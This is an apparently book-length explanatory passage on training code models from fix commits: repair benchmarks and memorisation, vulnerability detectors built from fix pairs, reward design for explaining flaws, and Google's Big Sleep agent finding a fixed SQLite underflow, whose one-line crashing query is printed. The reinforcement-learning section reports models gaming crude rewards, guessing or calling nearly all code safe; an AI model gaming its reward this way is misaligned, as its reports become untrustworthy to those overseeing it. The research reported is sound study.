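Every test case was a place where a human had already made a mistake, so a model that writes like a typical programmer would often make one there too. These numbers therefore do not mean that Codex wrote two bugs for every correct statement. By the same reasoning, the 2,267 fixes are human mistakes that Codex would have avoided.

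The study does show a limit of learning from snapshots, meaning files as they stood on one date. When two versions of a statement look equally plausible, a snapshot contains only one and gives no reason to prefer it, whereas a fix pair contains both in order and so shows which one a developer rejected.

That limit was weaker in the largest CodeGen model, which wrote 1.30 bugs for every fix, compared with 1.94 for the smallest. Comments also helped. When Jesse and colleagues put a comment before the statement, generated by a separate model from the corrected code, Codex wrote 5,149 fixes, more than twice as many as before, and 5,329 bugs. Part of that gain may have come from comments that gave away the answer. But comments generated from the buggy code also raised the number of fixes, to 3,880, although they raised the number of bugs as well. Codex was evidently already capable of writing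 many of these fixes but needed a description of the code's purpose, which a good commit message supplies.

### Published fixes in the training data

Researchers usually test program repair on bugs whose fixes are already public. A model that saw a fix in training may repeat it from memory, in which case its score overstates how well it would repair a new bug. The risk is greatest for Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs and their fixes from 2014. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) notes that ChatGPT could name every project in it. That is weak evidence that ChatGPT had memorized the fixes, so later researchers tested for the fixes themselves.

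Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, used two measures. One was the average negative log-likelihood of a corrected file with *T* tokens:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A value near zero means the model could predict almost every token. The other measure was how often the model produced the next five tokens exactly when given the preceding text. Files from 2024 GitHub projects, which the models were unlikely to have seen, served as a comparison for both measures.

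CodeGen's 6-billion-parameter version had an NLL of 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on the new Java files. It got 82% of the five-token sequences right on Defects4J and 48% on the new files. When Ramos and colleagues gave it the first lines of one corrected function, it wrote the next lines word for word, including the comments. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a newer model from Meta, had a much smaller gap, with 51% on Defects4J and 41% on the new files. The largest version of Gemma 2, a Google model from the same year, still had a gap of 14 points.

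A corrected file differs from the buggy one by only a few lines, so a model could score well on both measures after seeing only the buggy version. The new projects may also be harder to predict for other reasons. The word-for-word copying is stronger evidence, but it comes from individual examples.

A benchmark newer than the model can still contain fixes old enough for the model to have memorised. CodeGen also did unusually well on SWE-bench Lite, a set of Python bugs released after the model's training, because some of the fixes in it date from 2017. Leaving commits out of the training data would not prevent this memorisation, because every later snapshot of the project contains the corrected file.

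Ramos and colleagues measured memorisation and not its effect on repair scores. A simple calculation shows how the effect could work. If a model remembers a share *m* of the fixes and can repair a share *g* of the remaining bugs by itself, then:

score = m + (1 − m) × g

A low repair score can still be partly due to memorised fixes. For example, a model that remembers 15% of the fixes and repairs 20% of the other bugs would score 32%. *ASAD* (2026), a paper on debugging agents, argues that its best result on Defects4J, 32.5%, is too low for memorisation to be responsible, since a model that had memorised the fixes would repair nearly everything. This rules out only complete memorisation. The paper's better argument is that its adaptive method beat fixed ones, even though any help from memory should have been available to both.

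Another approach is to disguise the bugs. *CausalRepair* (2026) used Defects4J-Trans, a version of the benchmark in which the code is written differently but behaves the same. The paper's method repaired 289 of these bugs, while the DeepSeek model repaired 97 without it. Exact recall is unlikely to explain that difference. The test does not remove the effect of memory completely, because a model could still remember the idea behind a fix and apply it to the disguised code. Researchers can find out how much exact recall contributes to a published score by running the same system on the original and disguised bugs and comparing the results.

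### Newer data and newer models

The repair scores from this period are now of historical interest. OctoCoder was given a buggy function of a few lines and one attempt to fix it. Agents have since replaced this approach. They search a whole project for the cause of a failure, run the tests and revise their patches.

*Seed-Coder* (2025) used 74 million commits in pretraining, almost ten times as many as StarCoder and about 100 billion tokens in all. Its format gives the model the commit message, the project's README and list of folders, and the five existing files that a text search ranks as most relevant. The model must then predict which files the commit changed, and how. A format like this could include Calder's fix together with its test. Other developers moved to large collections of pull requests.

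*AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the earlier commit data as noisy, with terse messages, unrelated edits in the same commit and many changes by simple bots. It collects changes that people and coding agents made together. In a bug fix from this data, a model may have written the explanation of the bug, and a later model trained on that commit would learn the diagnosis whether or not anyone had checked it.

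## What pairs of vulnerable and fixed code teach a detector

OctoCoder learned from commits how to change code. Security researchers have also used commits to train detectors, which are models that judge whether code is vulnerable without having to correct it. A detector needs many examples of vulnerable and safe code, and every security fix seems to supply at least one of each.

### Turning security fixes into labels

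Researchers trained early neural detectors on artificial programs with planted flaws. The labels were reliable, but the planted flaws were easier to detect than real ones, according to the review *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026). Security fixes provided many examples of real flaws without requiring anyone to judge each function by hand.

The usual procedure starts with security fixes from public sources such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A program splits each changed file into functions. If the fix changed a function, the program labels the version before the fix "vulnerable" and the version after it "safe". It also labels every function the fix did not change "safe". Calder's fix to the photo viewer would yield the old `read_label()` as a vulnerable example, and the new `read_label()` and the other functions in `label.c`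 as safe ones.

Training then treats each function as a separate question. If *y* is 1 for a vulnerable function and 0 for a safe one, and *p* is the probability of a flaw that the detector assigns, the loss is:

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

This formula does not connect the two halves of a fix pair. The detector trains on the old `read_label()` and the new one at separate points, among thousands of other functions. It can lower its loss by using any feature that vulnerable functions tend to share, such as their length.

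### Where the labels go wrong

The procedure assumes that every function a security fix changes was vulnerable. Suppose Calder had also changed the function that draws labels, so that it shows a message when `read_label()` returns an error. The procedure would mark the old drawing function as vulnerable although nothing was wrong with it. Unrelated edits in the same commit, such as new spacing, cause the same mistake.

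*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines how often functions are wrongly labeled vulnerable. Three reviewers checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in Devign, a popular dataset, and judged that only 24% really were. People had chosen Devign's commits by hand, but many of those commits did not fix a vulnerability. For datasets with fully automatic labels, Ding and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 25% of the "vulnerable" labels were correct in BigVul, 52% in CVEfixes and 60% in DiverseVul. The figure for SVEN, whose makers checked every function, was 94%, but SVEN has only about 1,600 functions and covers nine types of weakness.

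Some flaws do not lie in any single function. A race condition, for example, arises when two parts of a program use the same data at the wrong moment. In other cases, whether a function is vulnerable depends on code outside it. If every caller of the old `read_label()` already rejected long labels, the missing check would do no harm, but a detector given only `read_label()` has no information about its callers. Nong and colleagues report that in one large benchmark, about one CVE in six has a label that nobody could reliably infer from the code supplied.

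The "safe" labels can be wrong too, and the accuracy figures above do not cover them. If the photo viewer's caption code were in `label.c`, Calder's fix would leave it unchanged and the program would label it safe. A detector would then learn to accept the variant that the fix could have helped it find.

Careless testing hid many of these problems. Ding and colleagues found that 18.9% of the vulnerable functions in CVEfixes' test data also appeared word for word in its training data. Researchers usually split functions at random, so a detector could train on the fixed version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning Based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that detectors with published F1 scores of up to 99% did worse when tested on entire codebases instead of only the code in fix commits.

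### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, and its results changed how researchers viewed the earlier scores. They merged the security fixes from four existing datasets and removed duplicates, including copies that differed only in spacing. They then accepted a function as vulnerable under either of two rules:

- It is the only function that the security fix changed.
- The NVD's description of the vulnerability names the function, or names its file and the fix changed no other function in that file.

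In manual checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. Both rules tend to select small, self-contained fixes, so flaws that involve several functions are probably underrepresented. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Ding and colleagues split the data by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for the final test.

StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.3% when trained and tested on BigVul. The same detector scored 3.1% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised the score only to 18.1%. Its accuracy on PrimeVul was 97% both times, but a program that always answered "safe" would also get 97% because so few of the test functions are vulnerable.

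F1 fell partly because vulnerable functions are rare in PrimeVul, which makes a high score harder to reach. To test whether this rarity had also hindered learning, Ding and colleagues trained another model, UniXcoder, giving more weight to mistakes on vulnerable functions. Its F1 rose by about three points at most. When the threshold was set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions, the detector still missed around 90% of the vulnerable ones.

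Another test used 564 fix pairs whose two versions shared at least 80% of their text. A detector passed a pair only if it labeled the old version vulnerable and the new one safe.

| Detector | Both right | Both "vulnerable" | Both "safe" | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, tuned on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5, tuned on PrimeVul | 1.2% | 5.3% | 91.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
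| Random guesses | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 did no better than guessing. The comparison is a little harsh, because a random guesser gives the two versions different answers half the time, while these detectors rarely did. When GPT-4 gave different answers, it was right in 73 pairs and had the versions backwards in 47. It therefore had a weak ability to tell which version was vulnerable, but in most pairs it gave both versions the same answer.

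### The semantic trap

PrimeVul left open whether better training data could teach a detector the difference between vulnerable and fixed code. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of safe example. They built two datasets, both containing about 24,700 vulnerable C and C++ functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes. One added 19,418 fixed versions of these functions, and the other added the same number of unrelated safe functions. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on both.

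The results for Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were typical:

| Safe examples in training | Safe examples in test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated code | Unrelated code | 84% | 23% |
| Unrelated code | Fixed versions | 97% | 94% |
| Fixed versions | Fixed versions | 72% | 62% |
| Fixed versions | Unrelated code | 77% | 75% |

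After training on unrelated code, the model seemed to detect vulnerabilities well until it was tested on fixed code, which it flagged almost as often as vulnerable code. Huang and colleagues call this failure the semantic trap. The model had learned which kinds of function tend to have flaws, perhaps those that parse input or handle memory, and fixing a function does not change its kind.

The 94% may overstate the problem. Both test sets draw their vulnerable functions from the same pool, yet the model flagged 84% of those functions in one set and 97% in the other. The test set with fixed versions may have included vulnerable functions that the model saw in training, which would explain the difference. A model that has memorized a vulnerable function would also tend to flag its nearly identical fix.

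Training on fix pairs helped a little. The gap between the share of vulnerable functions flagged and the share of fixed functions flagged grew from 3 points to 10 for Qwen3-8B, and it grew for the other four models too. The study's F1 scores don't reflect this improvement. On the pair test, Qwen3-8B's F1 was about 73% after training on unrelated code and 66% after training on pairs, but a detector that flagged everything would also get about 73%.

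However, what the models learned from pairs did not transfer to unrelated safe code, where the gap for Qwen3-8B shrank to 2 points and the gap for two of the other models was negative. A model that had learned to recognise a missing size check should have done so in both tests. The models may instead have learned to spot signs of a patch, such as an extra early return, which don't help to judge a function that nobody has patched.

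Two further tests suggest that the models relied on surface features. When Huang and colleagues made changes that do not affect how code behaves, such as renaming a function or adding a comment, F1 fell by 4 to 7 points. They also grouped fix pairs by how similar the two versions were, and Qwen3-8B's F1 rose from 50% on the most similar pairs to 63% on the least similar. This second result is weaker evidence because the correlation across individual pairs was very small, and because human experts also find tiny changes harder to judge.

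Huang and colleagues then trained the same models to explain their answers. A stronger model wrote the explanations for the training data and was given the correct label, the type of weakness and the developer's commit message. After this training, harmless edits to the code had almost no effect on F1. On the pair test, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 65% of fixed functions instead of 94% after training on unrelated code. But it also flagged only 69% of vulnerable functions, down from 97%, so most of the improvement came from flagging fewer functions overall.

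### Rewarding the right explanation

A detector can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten language models on 114 vulnerabilities and found that 30.3% of correct verdicts had wrong reasoning. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The actual flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as good practice. A developer who relied on this explanation would have left the vulnerability in place, and a variant analysis based on it would have searched for the wrong pattern.

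Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, compared ways of teaching a model to find the actual cause of a flaw. They started from fix pairs, added the code around each function, including the functions it calls and the data types it uses, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. To pass their test, a model must identify the cause of the flaw in the vulnerable version and must not report that flaw in the fixed version. The second requirement is lenient because a model can still pass if it reports some other flaw in the fixed code.

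For supervised tuning, Li and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write example explanations in two ways. In the first, it saw the vulnerability's description, the commit message and the diff. In the second, it saw only the code and made eight attempts, and they kept the explanations that identified the right cause. On fix pairs, the small model scored about three times as high with the second method as with the first. After the first, it invented details such as CVE identifiers, because it had learned from explanations that relied on information it would not have in the test. Huang and colleagues had used the first method, which may be one reason their explanations helped so little.

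Li and colleagues followed supervised tuning with reinforcement learning. For each function, the model writes a group of answers and another model scores them. If answer *i* gets the score *rᵢ*, training strengthens or weakens it according to:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that function.

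Whether reinforcement learning helped depended on how the model's answers were scored. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the correct verdict, the model did worse than before training, because lucky guesses scored as high as sound analysis. When they rewarded naming the right type of weakness, the model learned to call almost everything safe, because safe code was easier to get right. The model improved only when the judge also checked the cause it gave against the vulnerability's description, the commit message and the diff.

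The model got both halves of a pair right in 21.1% of attempts with the most detailed version of this reward, compared with 15.0% after supervised tuning alone and 7.5% with no tuning. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 21.6%. The small model reported the known flaw in neither version in 69% of attempts. Too much supervised tuning beforehand made reinforcement learning less effective, because the model tried a narrower range of answers.

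During reinforcement learning, the commit message and the diff only help to grade the detector's answers. A filter on the text that the model reads would therefore miss this use, just as it would miss tests that score repairs.

*Beyond True or False* reports a similar benefit from rewarding the reasoning. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write its analysis as a chain of steps, each naming the earlier steps it depends on. They rewarded both the structure of the chain and its conclusion. When the prompt named the type of weakness to look for, the model's F1 for correct reasoning was 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

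Li and colleagues also tried putting the vulnerable and fixed code from each pair into the same training batch, so that the model would update on both at once.

| Training data | Random order | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 18.77% | 18.78% | 18.90% |
| Without the easiest and hardest pairs | 16.02% | 15.71% | 17.07% |

The figures are the share of attempts that got both halves of a pair right. Li and colleagues recommend keeping pairs together, but the gain over random order is only 0.13 points on the full data, too small to mean much, and about one point on the reduced data. The effect may be modest because the formula above compares several answers about one function, never an answer about the old version with an answer about the new one.

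### Scoring both versions together

In *Cyber-JEV*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) include that comparison in the loss. Their detector takes one function at a time and returns a score without an explanation, so a security team can sort thousands of functions and review the riskiest first. They measured the overall ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

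Zhao and colleagues had few functions reliably labeled as vulnerable or safe. After they removed anything related to the test set, 197 vulnerable and 5,026 safe functions remained. Seventeen other archives added 3,357 vulnerable functions but no safe ones. When they simply combined the two sources, the model could guess the label from the style of the project, and its AUROC was 0.602, lower than the 0.688 they got by sorting the functions by length alone.

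Ordinary tuning on the smaller, reliable set gave a good AUROC of 0.804, but in 67.2% of 271 fix pairs, the tuned model rated the fixed version riskier than the vulnerable one. Zhao and colleagues think the model associated checks and error handling with dangerous code, since programmers write them where things can go wrong. A new check also usually makes a function longer, and longer functions are more often vulnerable. Length can't fully explain the errors, because the model also tended to rate the fixed version riskier when the fix had not made the function longer.

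Cyber-JEV uses the fix commits behind the vulnerable functions to recover the safe examples that the archives lack. Each group contains a vulnerable function, its fixed version and up to two unchanged functions from the same file. If *s₀* is the score of the vulnerable function and *s₁* to *sₘ* are the scores of the others, the loss for the group is:

loss = log(exp s₀ + exp s₁ + … + exp sₘ) − s₀

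The loss falls when the vulnerable function's score rises relative to the rest. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so learning that a whole project or file looks risky doesn't reduce it. For Calder's fix, the model would have to score the old `read_label()` above the new one, which differs only by the added condition. Zhao and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary loss, which they calculate only on the reliable set.

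They tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B, using the 271 pairs and two more sets from other projects. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the vulnerable version scored higher than the fixed one, so chance would give 50%.

| Training | 271 pairs | 72 pairs | 309 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 22.2% | 34.0% |
| Reliable set only, ordinary loss | 32.8% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| All groups, ordinary loss | 55.7% | 76.4% | 46.0% |
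| Cyber-JEV | 47.6% | 62.5% | 52.4% |
| Cyber-JEV with only fixed versions in the groups | 55.7% | 80.6% | 63.1% |

Cyber-JEV improved on ordinary tuning with the reliable set by 14.8 to 29.2 points and kept an AUROC of 0.814, but it was still slightly worse than chance on the main set of pairs. Groups with only the vulnerable function and its fix gave better results on every set, because the ranking loss then trained the model only to tell the two versions apart. The unchanged functions are there to reduce false alarms on code from unfamiliar projects. When Zhao and colleagues gave the ranking loss more weight, the model ordered more pairs correctly, but its AUROC fell by 0.026.

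This ranking test is easier than the one in PrimeVul. PrimeVul requires a detector to score the old version above the threshold for raising an alarm and the new version below it, while Cyber-JEV's test requires only that the old version score higher than the new one. A detector can therefore order a pair correctly and still flag both versions. When Zhao and colleagues set Cyber-JEV to raise 4,031 alerts on 7,270 functions, it missed only 16 of the 322 vulnerable ones, but more than nine in ten alerts were false.

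Ranking the fixed version as safer doesn't prove that the model found the cause of the flaw either. Many security fixes add a check, so a model could do well by learning to pick the version with the extra check. Cyber-JEV returns only a number, with no explanation to compare with the developer's diagnosis. Li and colleagues included that comparison in their reward, and their results are better evidence that a model can learn the cause of a flaw from a fix pair. A training method that combined the two would compare both versions directly and check the model's explanation of what changed.

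All of the 2026 training experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models of the time. The experiments show how hard it is for a small model to learn from fix pairs, but they do not measure what a large model gains from the millions of commits in its pretraining data.

Some developers now train detectors to search a whole project rather than judge one function at a time. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to do this with read-only commands and name the files that contain a vulnerability. Supervised tuning taught the models how to explore a project, and reinforcement learning then rewarded them for naming the right files. On 500 tasks from real projects, the largest model had an F1 of 0.223, close to that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. The prompt given to the Antares model described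 only a general type of weakness, with no past fix as an example of what the flaw might look like.

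## Big Sleep and the SQLite bug, 2024

Big Sleep, an agent from Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, could run the program it was examining, unlike the detectors trained on fix pairs. It started each search from a past commit. In early October 2024, it found a memory flaw in a development version of SQLite. Google Project Zero reported the flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The Big Sleep team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Google Cloud later credited Big Sleep with finding a flaw that attackers already knew about.

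### An agent with a debugger

Big Sleep grew out of Project Naptime, which Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers at Project Zero, described in June of that year. The team had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, mainly to automate variant analysis. It gives a language model four tools:

- The code browser shows the source of any function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- The Python tool does calculations and generates complicated inputs.
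- The debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it at a chosen line to inspect values.
- The reporter ends a run, either with a claim of success or because the agent cannot get further.

When the agent reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program crashed. Glazunov and Brand also compiled the program with AddressSanitizer, which stops a C program when it reads or writes memory out of bounds, an error that can otherwise go unnoticed.

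The researchers started many independent runs because getting a model to consider several theories about a program within one run, as they had hoped to do, was very inefficient. On the buffer overflow tests in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model that later found the SQLite flaw, scored 0.40 with one run per problem and 0.96 with ten. With the benchmark's original prompt and no tools, it scored 0.01 with one run or ten.

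Those tests used small artificial programs that always contained a bug. Glazunov and Brand warned that real research is harder, because much of the work is finding where to look.

### Why the search started from commits

Without a seed commit, an agent has to choose among thousands of functions and many kinds of mistake. Google Project Zero argued that the details of a fixed vulnerability remove much of this ambiguity, because the agent can start from a concrete theory that a similar bug probably exists elsewhere. The team also noted that attackers kept exploiting variants of patched bugs, as Stone's counts had shown. It concluded that fuzzing was missing these variants and that searching for them by hand was worth an attacker's time.

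The team chose SQLite because another group's AI system had found a less serious bug there in August, at a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The team collected a number of recent commits and manually removed trivial and documentation-only changes. In the prompt, they gave the agent a commit's message and diff and asked it to review the latest version of SQLite for related problems that might still be unfixed.

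The argument for this procedure assumes that the seed commit fixed a vulnerability, but the team did not limit its selection to security fixes, or even to bug fixes. A commit that added a feature could also have served as a seed, and the agent would have learned from it only which code had changed recently. That is still useful, because new code has had less testing. If the seed was a fix, the agent had another reason to look nearby, since Śliwerski and colleagues had found that fixes can themselves need fixing.

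### A column numbered −1

The flaw was in `generate_series`, an extension that produces a series of numbers as rows of a table. For example, `generate_series(0,100,5)` produces 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100. SQLite calls this a virtual table because the extension computes the rows during a query. The table has a visible column, `value`, and three hidden columns, `start`, `stop` and `step`, which hold the arguments. SQLite numbers the four columns from 0 to 3. Each row also has an identifier, the rowid, for which SQLite uses the column number −1.

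Before it runs a query, SQLite gives the extension a list of the query's conditions, such as "`start` equals 0". A function called `seriesBestIndex` goes through the list and notes the position of each condition it can use in an array of seven numbers, `aIdx`. The important lines are these:

```
iCol = pConstraint->iColumn - SERIES_COLUMN_START;
assert( iCol>=0 && iCol<=2 );
...
aIdx[iCol] = i;
```

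`SERIES_COLUMN_START` is 1, so the subtraction converts column numbers 1, 2 and 3 into array positions 0, 1 and 2.

| Condition on | Column number | Array position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value` | 0 | none | Earlier code handles it |
| `start` | 1 | 0 | Correct write |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 | Correct write |
| `step` | 3 | 2 | Correct write |
| rowid | −1 | −2 | Write below the array |

Each number in the array takes up four bytes, so position −2 is eight bytes below the start. CXSecurity's *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (2024), a copy of Google's bug report, includes a crash log that confirms this. The array occupied bytes 32 to 60 of the function's memory, and the write began at byte 24. Unlike Calder's label bug, which wrote past the end of an array, this one wrote before the beginning. Security researchers call it a stack buffer underflow because the array was on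 the stack, where a running function keeps its variables.

The damage depends on what the compiler places just below the array. In Google's tests, this was `pConstraint`, the pointer that the loop uses to find the next condition. The faulty write replaced half of this pointer with `i`, a position in the list of conditions, and the next pass through the loop followed the damaged pointer. The report therefore described the flaw as likely exploitable, but its impact as limited, because SQLite enables `generate_series` by default only in its command-line program, not in the library that other software includes.

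The second line of the code, the assertion, checks that the array position is 0, 1 or 2. A false assertion stops the program in a test build but does nothing in a release build. According to SQLite's documentation, leaving thousands of these checks on would make the program about three times slower. Google gave the agent a build with assertions on, so a position of −2 stopped the program before the faulty write, which a release build would have carried out.

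The assertion was correct when SQLite's developers added it in a 2018 commit to verify an assumption about the design. At that time, the code two lines above it skipped every column number below 1, including −1. In August 2024, the developers extended `generate_series` to use conditions on the `value` column too. A version of the extension's source file that includes this update handles column 0 separately and no longer skips −1. SQLite's developers use `assert` only for conditions that they believe they have proved. For less certain conditions, they use other checks that remain in release builds, along with code to handle a failure. The proof for this assertion depended on the line that skipped −1, so it stopped being valid when that line changed.

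### From the seed commit to the crash

The successful run started from commit 1976c3f7, which Google Project Zero described as fairly large and not obvious. The commit changed SQLite's query planner, which decides how to carry out a query. According to the agent's summary, it improved how the planner handles conditions shared between the branches of an OR when a query uses a virtual table. The agent inferred that the old code had probably mixed up the numbers that identify these conditions. It named two planner functions where a related mistake was most likely, `allocateIndexInfo` and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`, and began by reading the first.

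After several more steps, the agent tried to run a modified version of the test that came with the commit, but the test needed a virtual table from the `tcl` extension, which was missing from the agent's build. The agent searched the code for available virtual tables, listed several, and chose `generate_series`. It planned to write a query that would reach `whereLoopAddVirtualOne` and might trigger "incorrect constraint handling", although it was vague about what the mistake would be.

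When the planner function ran on a `generate_series` table, it called `seriesBestIndex`, and the assertion failed. The agent explained the flaw much better after the crash than before it. It traced the failure to the column number, noted that a condition on the rowid sets this number to −1, and wrote a query to trigger the flaw directly:

```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
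```

The debugger confirmed the crash, and the agent submitted a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

The discovery was partly due to chance. If the `tcl` extension had been available, the agent might have continued with the commit's own test and never tried `generate_series`. It also helped that a developer had written the assumption as an assertion six years earlier, because the failed check showed the agent the exact line and condition.

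The bug was a variant of the seed only in a loose sense. Both involved the way SQLite passes conditions to virtual tables, but their causes differed. The seed concerned how the planner numbers conditions, while the bug arose because one extension failed to handle a special column number. Google Project Zero remarked that finding loosely related bugs is common when people do variant analysis by hand, because understanding one bug often leads a researcher to others.

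The agent investigated one suspicion, caused a different failure along the way, and then worked out what had happened, rather than applying a known pattern to new code. The programmer Simon Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, attributed the success to pattern matching and concluded that describing an earlier vulnerability to a model is a great way to find new ones. That is a fair summary of why the team chose the method, but it makes the link between the earlier vulnerability and the new bug sound closer than it was in this run.

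### Why fuzzers had missed the bug

Fuzzing had missed the bug, even though the crashing query is one short line and people had been fuzzing SQLite for years. Google Project Zero found that the fuzzers' setup explained much of this. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, tested SQLite without the `generate_series` extension. Another setup included an older version of `seriesBestIndex` that did not have the flaw. A third tested the same command-line program as the agent but did not seem to be widely used. The flaw was also no more than about two months old.

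The team then tried to find the bug with AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer. It ran AFL on the command-line program with starting inputs that included the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. The team also tried adding the words to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms. It concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query.

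AFL prioritizes inputs that run code earlier inputs did not reach. In `seriesBestIndex`, a condition on the rowid can run the same lines as a condition on `stop`, with a different number in `iCol`, so AFL gets little indication that it is close to a crash.

The comparison has several limits. AFL is poorly suited to SQL, as the team acknowledged, because it alters text without regard to grammar and SQLite rejects most of the results. *SQUIRREL* (2020) presents a fuzzer that generates valid SQL and compares it with AFL on SQLite in repeated 24-hour tests. AFL's 30 crashes all came from one bug, while the paper's own fuzzer found that bug and one more. *Parser Knows Best* (2025) describes a fuzzer guided by SQL's grammar that found two SQLite bugs in a comparison where only one of the other tools found any. These differences are small, but they suggest that AFL's failure is weak evidence of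 how better-suited fuzzers would perform. The team also did not report how much computing the agent used, so the comparison cannot show which method used less.

A fuzzer designed for SQLite would have had a better chance of finding the bug. Chromium's *Fuzzing SQLite* is part of a collection of such fuzzers, which includes a grammar for SQL queries and separate fuzzers for expressions and date formatting. In *Assertion violation, Segmentation Fault, and Heap Buffer Overflow*, Maik (2023) reported what appeared to be four separate SQLite bugs from tests of grammar-based fuzzers at the University of Stuttgart. If its grammar included `generate_series` and conditions on the rowid, such a fuzzer could probably produce the crashing query quickly. Someone would first have to think of including them, whereas the agent chose the table on its own.

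The Big Sleep team was similarly cautious, calling its results highly experimental. It thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. But a fuzzer usually supplies only an input that causes a crash, so the team saw more promise in the agent's explanations, which could reduce the work of sorting and fixing bugs.

Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, was impressed but told IT Brew (2024) that the bug was relatively simple. He considered the need for full source code the biggest caveat, because it would rule out the same approach for products such as Windows. Brand told IT Brew that many research questions remained about finding much rarer flaws in larger programs.

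### The commit's share and training's share

The seed commit gave the agent a topic, the names of some planner functions and a test to adapt. The agent's summary of the commit mentions neither `generate_series` nor the rowid, so the commit probably did not point to the flaw itself.

The agent could use its code browser to find some of the missing information in SQLite's current code. The code lists the available virtual tables, and a comment beside the column number field explains that −1 means the rowid. The debugger then showed which assertion had failed. All of this was in the agent's context, but the agent could have obtained it without the seed.

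Training taught the model to read C, write SQL and interpret a debugger's output, and it also seems to have given the model specific knowledge of SQLite. In other runs, the agent often used `generate_series` without first looking up which virtual tables existed. In the published run it searched for them first, so it may not have needed that knowledge there.

The model could have learned all of this about `generate_series` from SQLite's manual, its source files or its users' questions, rather than from fix commits. It also probably had not memorised the flaw, since Glazunov and Brand were already testing Gemini 1.5 Pro in June 2024, two months before the update to the extension. Google may have updated the model in the meantime, but a later copy of the code would not have marked the line as wrong.

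To measure the two contributions, researchers would need to change one at a time. Let *F* mean that a run finds the flaw. Let θ be the model's usual weights and θ′ the weights of the same model trained without fix commits. Then:

effect of the seed = P(F | seed, θ) − P(F | no seed, θ)

effect of fix commits in training = P(F | seed, θ) − P(F | seed, θ′)

Google's successful run provides evidence only about P(F | seed, θ), which appears in both lines, and it gives a poor estimate of that probability. The team did not report how many commits or runs it had tried, so the result is consistent with very different success rates. If each run had a 1% chance of success, 200 runs would find the flaw at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If each run had a 30% chance, six runs would give about the same probability.

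The credit also cannot be divided by simply adding the two effects, because a seed may not help a model that does not understand the code or one that would have looked in the right place anyway.

Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, measured the first effect on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Google has not disclosed Big Sleep's architecture, as they note, which made its experiment hard for outsiders to repeat. Park and Yun built their own agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and used past bug reports as seeds. For comparison, they had a version without the reports look for bugs in the same parts of V8. They repeated the comparison at three levels of reasoning effort, and each run cost about $1,000.

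| Reasoning effort | Bugs found with past bugs as seeds | Bugs found without seeds |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 4 | 0 |

These results support Google's argument that a seed narrows the search. They suggest that different seeds also help by sending the agent to different places. Without seeds, 19% to 27% of the agent's ideas were too similar to ones it had already explored, compared with 1% to 8% with seeds. But the numbers of bugs are small, and Park and Yun ran each version only once at each level. Removing the past bugs also removed the stage of the agent that analysed them, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of the seeds. Nor does it measure the effect of training on fix commits, because the model's weights were the same throughout.

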